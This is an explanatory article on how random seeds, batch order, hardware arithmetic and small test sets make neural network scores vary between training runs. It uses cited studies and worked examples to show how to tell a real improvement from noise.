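# Telling a real improvement from run-to-run noise when comparing neural networks on small test sets

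## What a difference between two scores can mean

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically from examples. Researchers improve networks largely by trial and error. They change something about the training, train again, and compare the new score with the old one.

Suppose a team has a procedure A for training networks to sort photographs into ten classes, and an altered version B. The team trains one network with each and tests both on the same 500 photographs. A's network gets 450 right (90.0%) and B's gets 455 (91.0%). Training involves chance, so a second attempt at either procedure would probably have given a different score, and B may not be the better procedure.

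### How a training run produces a score

Training begins by setting the network's weights to small values from a random number generator. At this point the network is guessing, and on a ten-class task it is right about one time in ten. The program then shuffles the training examples and splits them into batches. For each batch, the network computes its answers, and a loss function measures how wrong they are as a single number. The program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch, and the program reshuffles the examples before each new one. The trained network uses the weights from the end of the last epoch.

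Training takes many steps even for small networks. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. With batches of 512 examples and 500 epochs, training took roughly 49,000 steps. Each step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a different random draw early on changes everything after it.

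The *recipe* is everything in this procedure except the random draws: the network's architecture, the training data, the optimiser (the rule for taking steps) and the settings. Summers and Dinneen used a maximum learning rate, or step size, of 0.40; changing it to 0.20 would make a different recipe. A *run* is one complete training. When they trained 100 networks and varied only the initial weights, they made 100 runs of one recipe. A *random seed* is the number that starts the random number generator. Seed 42 produces the same sequence of "random" numbers every time, and seed 43 produces a different one.

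The literature has no settled names for recipe and run. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, calls the recipe a training configuration. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, write of a "learning approach" that produces "models". Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, write of a "model" that produces "instances". "Model" means the trained network in Reimers and Gurevych but something close to the recipe in Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, so "model B beats model A" may be a claim about two networks or about two ways of making networks.

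A network can memorise its training examples, so a fair score has to come from examples not used in training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021), the speech dataset TIMIT, whose first prototype came out in December 1988, already had this split.

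The test score estimates the network's *true accuracy*, the accuracy it would have on unlimited new data from the same source, which nobody can observe directly. A network with a true accuracy of 89.9% might get 450 photographs right in one set of 500 (90.0%) and 443 in another (88.6%). Variation due to which photographs happen to be in the test set is called *test-set noise*. In a set of 500, each photograph counts for 0.2 percentage points, so B's one-point lead over A amounts to five photographs.

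### What the one-point gap can consist of

Reimers and Gurevych write a test score as the network's true performance plus a noise term from the finite test set. True performance itself varies from run to run, so the score of a single network has three parts:

score = recipe's average true accuracy + luck of the run + luck of the test set

Subtracting A's score from B's gives

observed gap = method effect + difference in run luck + difference in test-set luck

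The *method effect* is the difference between the average scores of the two recipes over all the runs each could produce. If A averages 90.2% and B averages 90.4%, the method effect is 0.2 points, whatever one pair of runs happens to show. Here are some made-up combinations, in percentage points, with positive numbers favouring B:

| What happened | Method effect | Run luck | Test-set luck | Observed gap |
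|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's change does all the work | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| The change does nothing; B had the luckier run | 0.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| The change does nothing; the photographs suit B's network | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| A small gain plus luck | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| The change does harm | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| A real gain that noise hides | +1.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

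The team sees only the last column, which shows the same scores, 91.0 against 90.0, in the first five cases. In the sixth, a recipe that is actually one point better scores 0.4 points worse, and a team working from single runs would probably drop it. That mistake is harder to catch than a false success, because people rarely go back to check an abandoned idea.

Both kinds of luck affect a retrained network's score, because its true accuracy changes slightly and it gets a different handful of the 500 photographs wrong. *Run-to-run noise* is the whole spread of scores among runs of one recipe, from both causes. If five runs of A score between 89.4% and 90.8%, that spread is A's run-to-run noise. Jordan proved that the variance of test scores is on average at least as large as the variance of true accuracy, so this noise tends to be larger than the real differences among the networks.

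In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) adapted existing language models to reason in Greek, but accuracy on a 1,000-question test did not improve. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one recipe, changing only the seed. Seeds 42, 43 and 44 scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a 7.7-point range that was wider than any of the differences they had been trying to explain. They had estimated test-set noise at ±3.4 points. Three runs are too few to establish how often a run scores as low as the second, but that one low score was enough to overturn their explanation of the earlier results.

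According to Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, researchers began reporting one run per recipe when computing power was scarce, and this became common practice as datasets and networks grew. Reimers and Gurevych challenged the practice in 2018 by applying a standard significance test to pairs of networks trained with the same recipe on seven language tasks. They found a significant difference in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task, although the intended rate was 5%.

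The test was sound, because two networks trained with the same recipe can differ in true accuracy, and the test detected such a difference. The mistake is to treat a difference between two networks as a difference between two recipes.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Telling a real improvement from run-to-run noise takes more runs. Suppose the team trains recipe A four more times and scores every network on the same 500 photographs. The five scores are 90.0, 89.4, 90.2, 89.6 and 90.8, and their average is 90.0.

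The *standard deviation* measures how far single runs typically fall from the average. For these five runs, the squared differences from the average add up to 1.20. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 0.30, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.55 points.

The *standard error* measures the uncertainty of the average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 0.55/√5, or 0.24 points. More runs shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation. With twenty runs and the same scatter, the standard error would be 0.12, but the next single run would still typically land about half a point from the average.

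A *confidence interval* is a range built around the average to contain the true value at a stated rate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the usual formula for a small number of runs, which is the average plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier allows for the fact that a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For five runs and a 95% interval it is 2.78, so the interval is 90.0 ± 0.68, or 89.3 to 90.7. The 95% means that if the team repeated the whole five-run experiment many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the recipe's average. Because all five networks were tested on the same 500 photographs, the interval applies only to the recipe's average on those photographs.

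An error bar in a chart may show a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% confidence interval. For the same five runs, its half-width would be 0.55, 0.24 or 0.68 respectively. Under the conference checklist in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors should therefore state whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which sources of variation it captures.

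The standard deviation also lets us estimate how often a comparison will miss a real gain. Suppose scores for A and B vary equally from run to run, and both follow a bell curve. The difference between one run of each then has a standard deviation of 0.55 × √2, or about 0.78 points. If B is really one point better, it will still score lower than A in about one single-run comparison in ten. If it is half a point better, it will score lower in about one in four.

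### Where randomness enters

Chance can affect a score at many places between the raw data and the final network. Two of them come before the run starts:

- Data split. Someone has to decide, usually with a random draw, which examples go into the training set and which into the test set.
- Hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not adjust by itself, such as the learning rate. Researchers try many values and keep the best, and another search might have ended elsewhere. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, include even a search over a fixed grid of values, which draws no random numbers, because the researcher's choice of range and spacing is arbitrary.

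The rest act during the run:

- Initial weights. The generator draws them from a distribution, often a bell curve centred on zero.
- Batch order. Each shuffle decides which examples share a batch and when they reach the network.
- Data augmentation. The program alters training images at random, for instance by cropping them or mirroring them left to right, to stretch a limited dataset.
- Dropout. At each step the program sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero, a common way to reduce memorising.
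- Noise in a diffusion model's loss. A diffusion model is an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. Its training mixes noise into real images and scores how well the network finds the way back. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, stress that the loss draws fresh noise at every gradient step, so this source stays active however long training lasts.
- Hardware arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Graphics processors split sums among many parallel units, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

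Setting a seed fixes the random number generator's draws, but does not by itself fix the hardware arithmetic. PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that identical seeds may still give different results on different processors or software releases.

A repeatable score doesn't settle which method is better. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent trained eight architectures on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, several times with different initial weights, and the ranking changed from trial to trial. The ranking was much steadier on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs. A team that had fixed one seed on MNIST could have reproduced its ranking every time, with no sign that another seed would have produced a different winner.

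## Why the same recipe gives different networks

Some sources of randomness in training are far larger than others. Redrawing the initial weights replaces nearly every number in the network, whereas adding the same numbers in a different order may change one weight in its ninth digit. In networks trained for many epochs, the larger changes spread the scores hardly more than the smaller ones, because training enlarges small differences.

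### How a small difference grows

Each training step computes the gradient at the current weights. If two runs have slightly different weights, they get slightly different gradients, so their next steps also differ. The shape of the loss determines whether the gap then widens or closes.

Take a network with a single weight, w, and let its loss be (w² − 1)²/4. The loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, and between them it rises to 0.25 at w = 0. The gradient is w³ − w. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step replaces w by 1.5w − 0.5w³, so a small w grows by about half at every step. Two runs that start a hair apart, on either side of zero, go like this:

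| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.058 | −0.058 | 0.115 |
| 15 | 0.417 | −0.417 | 0.833 |
| 20 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 2.000 |

The gap between the two weights has grown a thousandfold. Both runs have reached a loss of zero, so they are equally good, but they are different networks. With a bowl-shaped loss such as w²/2, by contrast, the gradient is w and each step halves both weights, so the gap halves too.

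Summers and Dinneen trained models on CIFAR-10 after changing one initial weight by the smallest possible amount. In a linear model, which has no hidden layers and a bowl-shaped loss, this did not change the final prediction for any test image. With one hidden layer added, the same change made final accuracy vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated how a small difference grows in deeper networks. They trained a network for a while, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and trained both to the end with identical batches, augmentations and arithmetic, so only that change could make them differ. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. In the one-weight example, the barrier is 0.25. On CIFAR-10, changing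 a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier between the final networks.

A barrier could appear even between two networks that behave identically, since reordering the neurons within a layer changes the weights but not the behaviour. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would align the two networks, but the barriers did not shrink. A better search might find one, but they think that unlikely. They also found that the distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially over training, so the steady multiplication in the one-weight example is a simplification.

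The same recipe doesn't always give equally good networks, because some runs fail outright. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained a small network called LeNet5 sixteen times. The best run reached 99.0% accuracy, but four runs stayed below 20%.

### The single-bit experiment

Summers and Dinneen trained the 14-layer classifier described earlier with every source of chance held fixed and got 90.0%. Then they repeated the run exactly, except for the smallest possible change to one weight in the first layer. They flipped the last bit of its 32-bit representation, which might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

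After one epoch the two runs differed in accuracy by 0.18 points. The difference grew to 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three, when one network scored 41.27% and the other 30.85%. By the end of training their accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the networks still differed. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a different weight each time, two of the resulting networks typically gave different answers on 10.6% of the test photographs.

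That is what other sources of chance do as well. For each row below they trained 100 networks, varying only the item named:

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Photographs on which two networks differ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Batch order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Graphics-processor arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
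| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| All the sources above except the single bit | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The standard deviations are themselves uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02, so the order of the rows means little. Changing a single bit produced about four fifths of the full spread. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, the spread was 0.09 points from the single bit and 0.10 from everything together, with 20 runs each. The bit had less effect on MNIST, where the spread was 0.035 points against 0.046 for everything together, and two networks differed on about half as many digits.

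Jordan repeated the test with a different network and far more runs. He multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start and compared the result with an untouched run from the same seed. After 128 epochs, the two networks gave different predictions on 5.14% of the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 5.19% for runs with different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

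In Jordan's replication, varying one source of randomness produced the whole run-to-run spread only when training was long enough. He used separate seeds for initial weights, batch order and augmentation, and trained 4,000 networks for each combination he compared. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 when all three varied. After 4 epochs, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45. One source was enough in runs of about 32 epochs or more, but not in runs of under 16.

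The timing of the disturbance also matters. In Kwok and colleagues' main experiment, a change that produced a large barrier at the start of training produced a much smaller one if it came only 0.5% of the way through. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for 50 of their 500 epochs before letting the seeds differ, and the final accuracies still spread nearly as much as if the seeds had differed throughout. These results seem to conflict, but Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else identical afterwards, while Summers and Dinneen let every later shuffle or augmentation differ, which amounts to tens of thousands of new disturbances. Shuffles and augmentations also differ throughout ordinary runs, so holding the first few epochs fixed would not do much to reduce the spread in their results.

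The recipe affects how unstable training is. Kwok and colleagues got smaller barriers from a wider, shallower network and from a longer warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate climbs to its maximum. Combining the two shrank the barriers further but did not remove them. Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy varied more in narrow networks, with a standard deviation of 0.86 points at an eighth of the standard width and 0.13 at eight times the standard width, although the wide networks were probably also more accurate. Changing the optimiser, clipping large gradients and varying the training length from 50 to 2,000 epochs made no useful difference to the spread.

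Fine-tuning a network already trained on other data usually makes runs more stable. Kwok and colleagues found this clearly for image classifiers, but the effect was less dependable for language models. On two of the language tasks, the starting point with the most prior training gave the largest barriers.

### What batch order does

Batch order affects the trained network even though every run sees the same examples once per epoch. Each gradient comes from a single batch, so it is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, and each update starts from the weights left by the previous one.

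Suppose again that there is one weight, w, which starts at 0, and that the learning rate is 0.5. The loss is lowest at w = 1 for batch P and at w = 3 for batch Q, and the gradient is w − 1 for P and w − 3 for Q.

- P then Q: the weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 1.75.
- Q then P: the weight goes from 0 to 1.5, then to 1.25.

One epoch on the same data, with the batches in a different order, has given two different weights. The later batch affects the result more because its step is the most recent. Real shuffling also changes which examples share a batch, so one run computes gradients that the other never does.

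This disagreement stays small when the loss is bowl-shaped. Summers and Dinneen's linear model had a standard deviation of 0.10 points with all sources varying, compared with 0.30 for the network with one fully connected hidden layer. In the deeper network, training amplifies even a small difference caused by batch order, which is why shuffling alone produced as much variation as the other rows of the table.

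### How the sources compare

The table comes from training on one fixed dataset. Bouthillier and colleagues extended the comparison to five tasks: classifying photographs, outlining objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 times, randomly varying only that source.

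In a study of five tasks, resampling the data caused the most variance. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as batch order. Hyperparameter search, repeated 20 times for each of three search methods, added on average about as much as the initial weights. Four of the tasks were made exactly repeatable, so numerical noise contributed nothing there. The object-outlining task would not repeat even with all seeds fixed, so it was run 200 times that way and the remaining spread was reported separately. The variance measured for any other source on that task includes this numerical noise.

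Data resampling's top ranking needs careful interpretation. For each repeat, Bouthillier and colleagues drew a new training set, with some examples appearing more than once, and tested on examples that the draw had missed, so the test set changed too. On the three classification tasks, the spread they saw was close to what the limited size of the test set would produce by itself. The result therefore reflects the small test sets more than the networks' sensitivity to their training data.

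Bouthillier and colleagues warn that the separate variances do not add up to the total. The figures in the table make the point. If the first four sources each shifted the score independently, their variances would add:

0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22² = 0.217

If the variances from the four sources simply added, the standard deviation would be 0.47 points, nearly twice the 0.26 that Summers and Dinneen measured with all four varying. The sources overlap because varying any one of them is enough to give a more or less arbitrary network from the set the recipe can produce. Varying a second source gives a different network from the same set, much as reshuffling a shuffled pack of cards changes the order without making it more random. Even short training shows some overlap. In Jordan's one-epoch runs, varying a single source gave 25% to 40% less variance than varying all three. If the three sources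 contributed equally and their variances simply added, each alone would give 67% less.

To eliminate run-to-run noise in a long training run, a team has to remove every source of variation, down to single-bit differences, which makes the runs identical. Fixing only the batch order won't halve the noise, and neither will removing any other single source.

### Initial weights or batch order?

Several studies have nevertheless tried to rank these two, and they disagree:

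- Initial weights matter more. As Jordan recounts, Fort and colleagues (2019) found this when the learning rate was below its best value.
- Initial weights matter more. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 five times per setting. Two runs gave different answers on 7.96% of test photographs when both sources varied. Fixing the initial weights cut this to 5.74%. Fixing the batch order and augmentation left it at 7.87%.
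- The two matter about equally, according to Bouthillier and colleagues' own text. Jordan reads the same results as putting batch order ahead.
- Initial weights matter more. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, drew this conclusion from a language model with 163 million weights.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Bhojanapalli and colleagues counted differing answers, while Bouthillier and colleagues measured the spread of scores, and two networks can differ on many photographs yet get the same number right. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' runs, the margins on the accuracies were ±0.12 points with both sources varying, ±0.11 with fixed initial weights and ±0.15 with fixed batch order, so there is no sign that fixing the weights steadied the score. But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Summers and Dinneen also counted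 differing answers and found no gap between sources.

Training length and step size are better candidates. A short run, or one with small steps, has less chance to move far from its starting point, so the starting point should affect the result more. That fits Fort and colleagues' low learning rate and Jordan's short runs, where the sources of randomness did not yet produce the full spread.

The meaning of "initial weights" also varies between experiments. For their two language tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues started from BERT, a language model that Google had already trained, and redrew only the weights of the final classifying layer, so nearly all of the network began identically in every run. That is a normal way to use BERT, but it shows little about the effect of redrawing a whole network.

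Thomas made only three runs per condition, each costing over $50, and measured the loss on a test set, where lower is better. Varying the seed for the initial weights gave 3.6814, 3.6739 and 3.6643. Varying the seed for the training loop gave 3.6915, 3.6814 and 3.6805. He reported standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.009, but he hadn't divided by the number of runs. The usual formula, which divides by one less than that number, gives 0.0086 and 0.0061. If the two sources were equally noisy, three runs of each would still make the initial weights look at least this much noisier roughly one time in three. His training-loop seed changed dropout, not batch order, so the result doesn't directly compare initial weights with batch order.

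Summers and Dinneen (100 runs per condition) and Jordan (4,000) both found almost no difference between the two in long training from random weights. Whether this holds for short runs and fine-tuning is an open question, and the answer probably depends on the recipe.

### What fixing the seed does

Training runs with the same seed sometimes give different results. Pham and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 sixteen times with the same seeds, software and model of graphics processor. The seeds fixed the initial weights, batch order, dropout and augmentation, but accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. That 2.9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, if the scores follow a bell curve. It was the largest gap they found among their identical-seed experiments, so it is not typical.

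They traced such differences to the software and hardware beneath the recipe:

- Several processes prepared training data in parallel, and whichever finished first delivered its examples first. The batch order could change despite a fixed seed.
- The library that runs calculations on the graphics processor timed several methods at the start of each run and kept the fastest. The winner could differ between runs, and so could its rounding.
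- Parallel threads added numbers in a varying order, the rounding effect already described.

Of the 901 researchers and practitioners who answered Pham and colleagues' survey, 83.8% were unaware of this variation or unsure whether it existed. Pham and colleagues also sampled recent conference papers and found 225 that trained and evaluated networks. Only about a fifth of those used repeated runs to measure the variation.

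The sixteen runs used TensorFlow 1.14, which is now old. There is less evidence on current software, but it is more encouraging. Thomas reran his baseline in PyTorch with the same seed, on a different rented machine more than a month later, and the final weights were identical bit for bit. He had set only the seeds, although a separate fine-tuning project had also needed settings that force repeatable arithmetic. Given PyTorch's warning about processors and releases, identical-seed runs can still differ, but on a fixed set-up the differences are often avoidable if slower runs are acceptable. Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at about 15% for the library they tested. A simple check is to run the same seed twice and compare the weights.

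Even if a run is perfectly repeatable, its score is only one of those the recipe could produce. Thomas's repeatable baseline, with seed 42, had a test loss of 3.6915. He then trained six more networks with the same recipe but different seeds, and all six did better. He had earlier compared a series of recipe changes with the seed-42 run, and gradient clipping, for instance, had lowered the loss by 0.014. Changing only the seed lowered it by 0.018 with seed 22 and by 0.038 with seed 67.

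## How a small test set makes equally good networks score differently

Thomas's seed 67 gave a lower test loss than his seed 42. The seed 67 network may be better on new text in general, or only on the text in his test set, and one score per run isn't enough to tell which. Jordan distinguished these two effects for image classifiers by training networks with the same recipe tens of thousands of times.

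### Is a lucky run a better network?

Jordan trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length that differed only in their seed. A network trained for 0 epochs still has its random initial weights.

| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
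| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

The 64-epoch runs averaged 94.42%, but some seeds passed 95%, about a tenth fewer errors than average. To find out whether those seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test photographs into odd- and even-numbered halves and scored every network on each, since a better network should do better on both.

After 64 epochs, doing well on one half of the test set hardly predicted doing well on the other. The best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, compared with about a quarter of a point better than average on the first, if the scores follow a bell curve. The single best run on the first half scored below average on the second. After 4 epochs, by contrast, runs that did well on one half usually did well on the other.

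### Each network gets a different handful wrong

The halves became unrelated because fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks got test photograph 776 right, and 60.7% got photograph 796 right. If the two results were independent, 36.2% × 60.7%, or 21.97%, of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% actually did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test photographs, Jordan found only five for which the actual percentage differed from the one predicted this way by two percentage points or more.

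A test score then behaves like the average of 10,000 separate coin tosses, each with its own bias. A photograph that every network gets right adds nothing to the spread between runs. One that half the networks get right adds the most. If pᵢ is the share of runs that get photograph i right, and n is the number of photographs, then

variance of the test score = (1/n²) × the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all photographs

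For the 64-epoch runs this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

If some runs produced better networks, those networks would be more likely to get any given photograph right. Errors on different photographs would then rise and fall together, and the scores would spread more than separate coin tosses do. Jordan proved that this excess variance, multiplied by n/(n − 1) for a test set of n photographs, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. The rounded standard deviations give an excess variance of 0.149² − 0.145², or about 0.0012, and its square root is 0.034 points. Jordan's own estimate of the standard deviation in true accuracy is 0.033 points.

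Two of these networks typically differ by about 0.05 points in true accuracy and about 0.2 points in test score. A team that retrained until a network passed 95% would get a higher test score but almost no gain in true accuracy. On ImageNet, 1,000 runs of an 18-layer classifier similarly had a standard deviation of 0.118 points in test accuracy and 0.034 points in true accuracy.

### Predicting the spread from the error rate

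Jordan also derived a way to estimate this spread without training many networks. It depends on calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 to hold approximately for neural networks. If a recipe is calibrated, then among the photographs that 30% to 40% of its runs label "cat", 30% to 40% really are cats.

Suppose a task has two classes, positive and negative. By calibration, among the cases that a share q of runs label positive, a share q really are positive.

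- On a case that is positive, a share 1 − q of runs are wrong.
- On a case that is negative, a share q of runs are wrong.

The error rate on these cases is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). The variance of a right-or-wrong result across runs is q(1 − q) in both situations, which is exactly half the error rate. With q = 0.9, for example, the error rate is 18% and the variance is 0.09. The same ratio applies at every value of q, so the average variance per case is half the recipe's error rate. Averaging over n cases divides it by n:

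variance between runs ≈ error rate/(2n)

The exact formula adds the variance in true accuracy multiplied by (1 − 1/n), a term that is negligible for Jordan's long runs. He tested the rule on 511 two-class tasks, made by labeling some of CIFAR-10's ten classes positive and the rest negative. The predicted spreads matched the measured ones with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

For a two-class recipe with a 10% error rate, the rule gives the following standard deviations in percentage points. The last column shows the usual textbook estimate, from the binomial formula.

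| Test cases | One run | Difference between two runs | One run, binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 | 1.34 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

On 500 cases, two equally good networks would score at least a point apart nearly half the time. Halving the spread takes four times as many cases. The first row uses the size of the sentence-pair test in Bouthillier and colleagues' study. Their networks got about a third of those pairs wrong, and at that error rate the rule gives a spread of 2.5 points for one run.

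With more than two classes, the rule gives a range. Jordan proved that the variance is at least the error rate divided by n times the number of classes. The same algebra shows that the part of the variance due to independent errors is at most the error rate divided by 2n. For the 64-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, with an error rate of 5.58%, these limits correspond to standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.17 points, and the measured 0.149 is near the top. For the team with 500 photographs, ten classes and 10% error, the limits are 0.45 and 1.00 points, so equally good networks could produce the 0.55 that the team found in five runs of recipe A. With that spread, two runs of A would differ by a point or more about one time in five.

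Recipes with the same average accuracy can vary by different amounts between runs. Jordan trained one version of his recipe on 20% of the training data and another without augmentation. Both averaged about 87.5% accuracy, but the one without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance between runs, and he did not find out why.

Calibration is easy to check because it implies that two networks from the same recipe disagree on as many cases as one network gets wrong. Summers and Dinneen's classifier had an error rate of about 10%, and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of photographs. However, the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, above the rule's maximum of 0.22 for independent errors. If the recipe was calibrated, the excess implies that true accuracy varied by at least 0.13 points between runs, several times as much as between Jordan's runs.

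### Why the binomial formula gives a larger number

The binomial formula puts the variance of a score on n test cases at error rate × (1 − error rate)/n. It overestimated the variance between Jordan's runs by a factor of about 2.5 because it treats every test case as equally hard. Most photographs are easy enough that nearly every run gets them right, and a few are so odd that nearly every run gets them wrong, so neither kind adds much to the spread between runs.

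The binomial formula is right when each network gets a new test set. The score then varies because networks differ on borderline cases and because some test sets contain more hard cases than others. At a 10% error rate in a two-class task, the binomial variance per case is 0.09, of which 0.05 comes from variation between runs and 0.04 from variation in how hard the cases are. Bouthillier and colleagues drew new test cases for every repeat, which is why the formula fitted their results.

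A team that scores all its networks on one fixed test set sees only the 0.05 spread between runs, which understates the total uncertainty about how the recipe would do on new cases.

### What more runs can and cannot remove

A typical comparison trains k networks with each of two recipes, scores them all on the same n test cases, and compares the averages. If the two recipes are equally noisy, the variance of the gap between the averages has three parts:

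variance of the gap = 2R/k + 2I/(kn) + D/n

- R is the run variance, meaning how much true accuracy varies between runs of one recipe.
- I is the run-by-case variance, which comes from each run getting its own handful of borderline cases wrong. For a calibrated two-class recipe it is about half the error rate.
- D is the variance, over cases, of the true difference between the recipes. On any given case, recipe A has some chance of producing a network that gets it right, and B has another. D measures how much the gap between those two chances changes from case to case.

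More runs shrink the first two parts but not D/n, and more test cases shrink the last two but not 2R/k.

The last part is easy to overlook, so here is a made-up example. Suppose B raises the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points on 2% of cases, lowers it by 50 points on another 2%, and changes nothing elsewhere. The method effect is exactly zero, and D is 0.01. With I at 0.05 and R at Jordan's value, the standard deviation of the gap in percentage points is:

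| Runs per recipe | 500 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.10 |

On average, a test set of 500 would contain ten cases that favour B and ten that favour A. Suppose this one contains fourteen that favour B and eight that favour A. B's networks will then average three more right answers than A's, a lead of 0.6 percentage points. With 100 runs of each recipe, that lead would be more than four standard errors from zero if the team counted only the variation between runs. More seeds would keep showing this lead, even though B is no better than A on new cases. Roughly one test set in five would have an imbalance at least this large, in one direction or the other.

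This matters only if the team wants to make a claim about cases beyond those 500. Most researchers do, and small datasets are common. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) reports that among the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half had fewer than 1,000 examples in total. It lists several medical datasets among the small ones. The paper also gives a formula for the variance of the average score when one dataset is repeatedly re-split into training and test parts. The variance falls as the number of splits grows, but it levels off at a value set by the size of the dataset.

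### When runs differ in true accuracy

Jordan's finding that all runs are about equally good applies to long, stable training tested on data like the training data. He found clear exceptions, and his estimate of the variation in true accuracy shows how large they are:

| Recipe and test | Runs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
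| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT base, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT large, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Nearly all the spread in test accuracy after 4 epochs came from differences in the networks' true accuracy. A learning rate that is too high also makes true accuracy vary, though by less. Doubling the learning rate from its best value, 0.5, raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold.

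The two BERT rows come from the same task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, with 1,725 test pairs. For the smaller version of BERT, choosing a good seed made almost no difference. The 15% of seeds that scored best on the validation set, a separate set for choosing between networks, were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For the larger version, accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between seeds, and most of that variation would carry over to new sentences. In a comparison with the larger version, 2R/k is the biggest part of the variance, so the way to reduce the variance is to add runs, and a bigger test set would hardly help.

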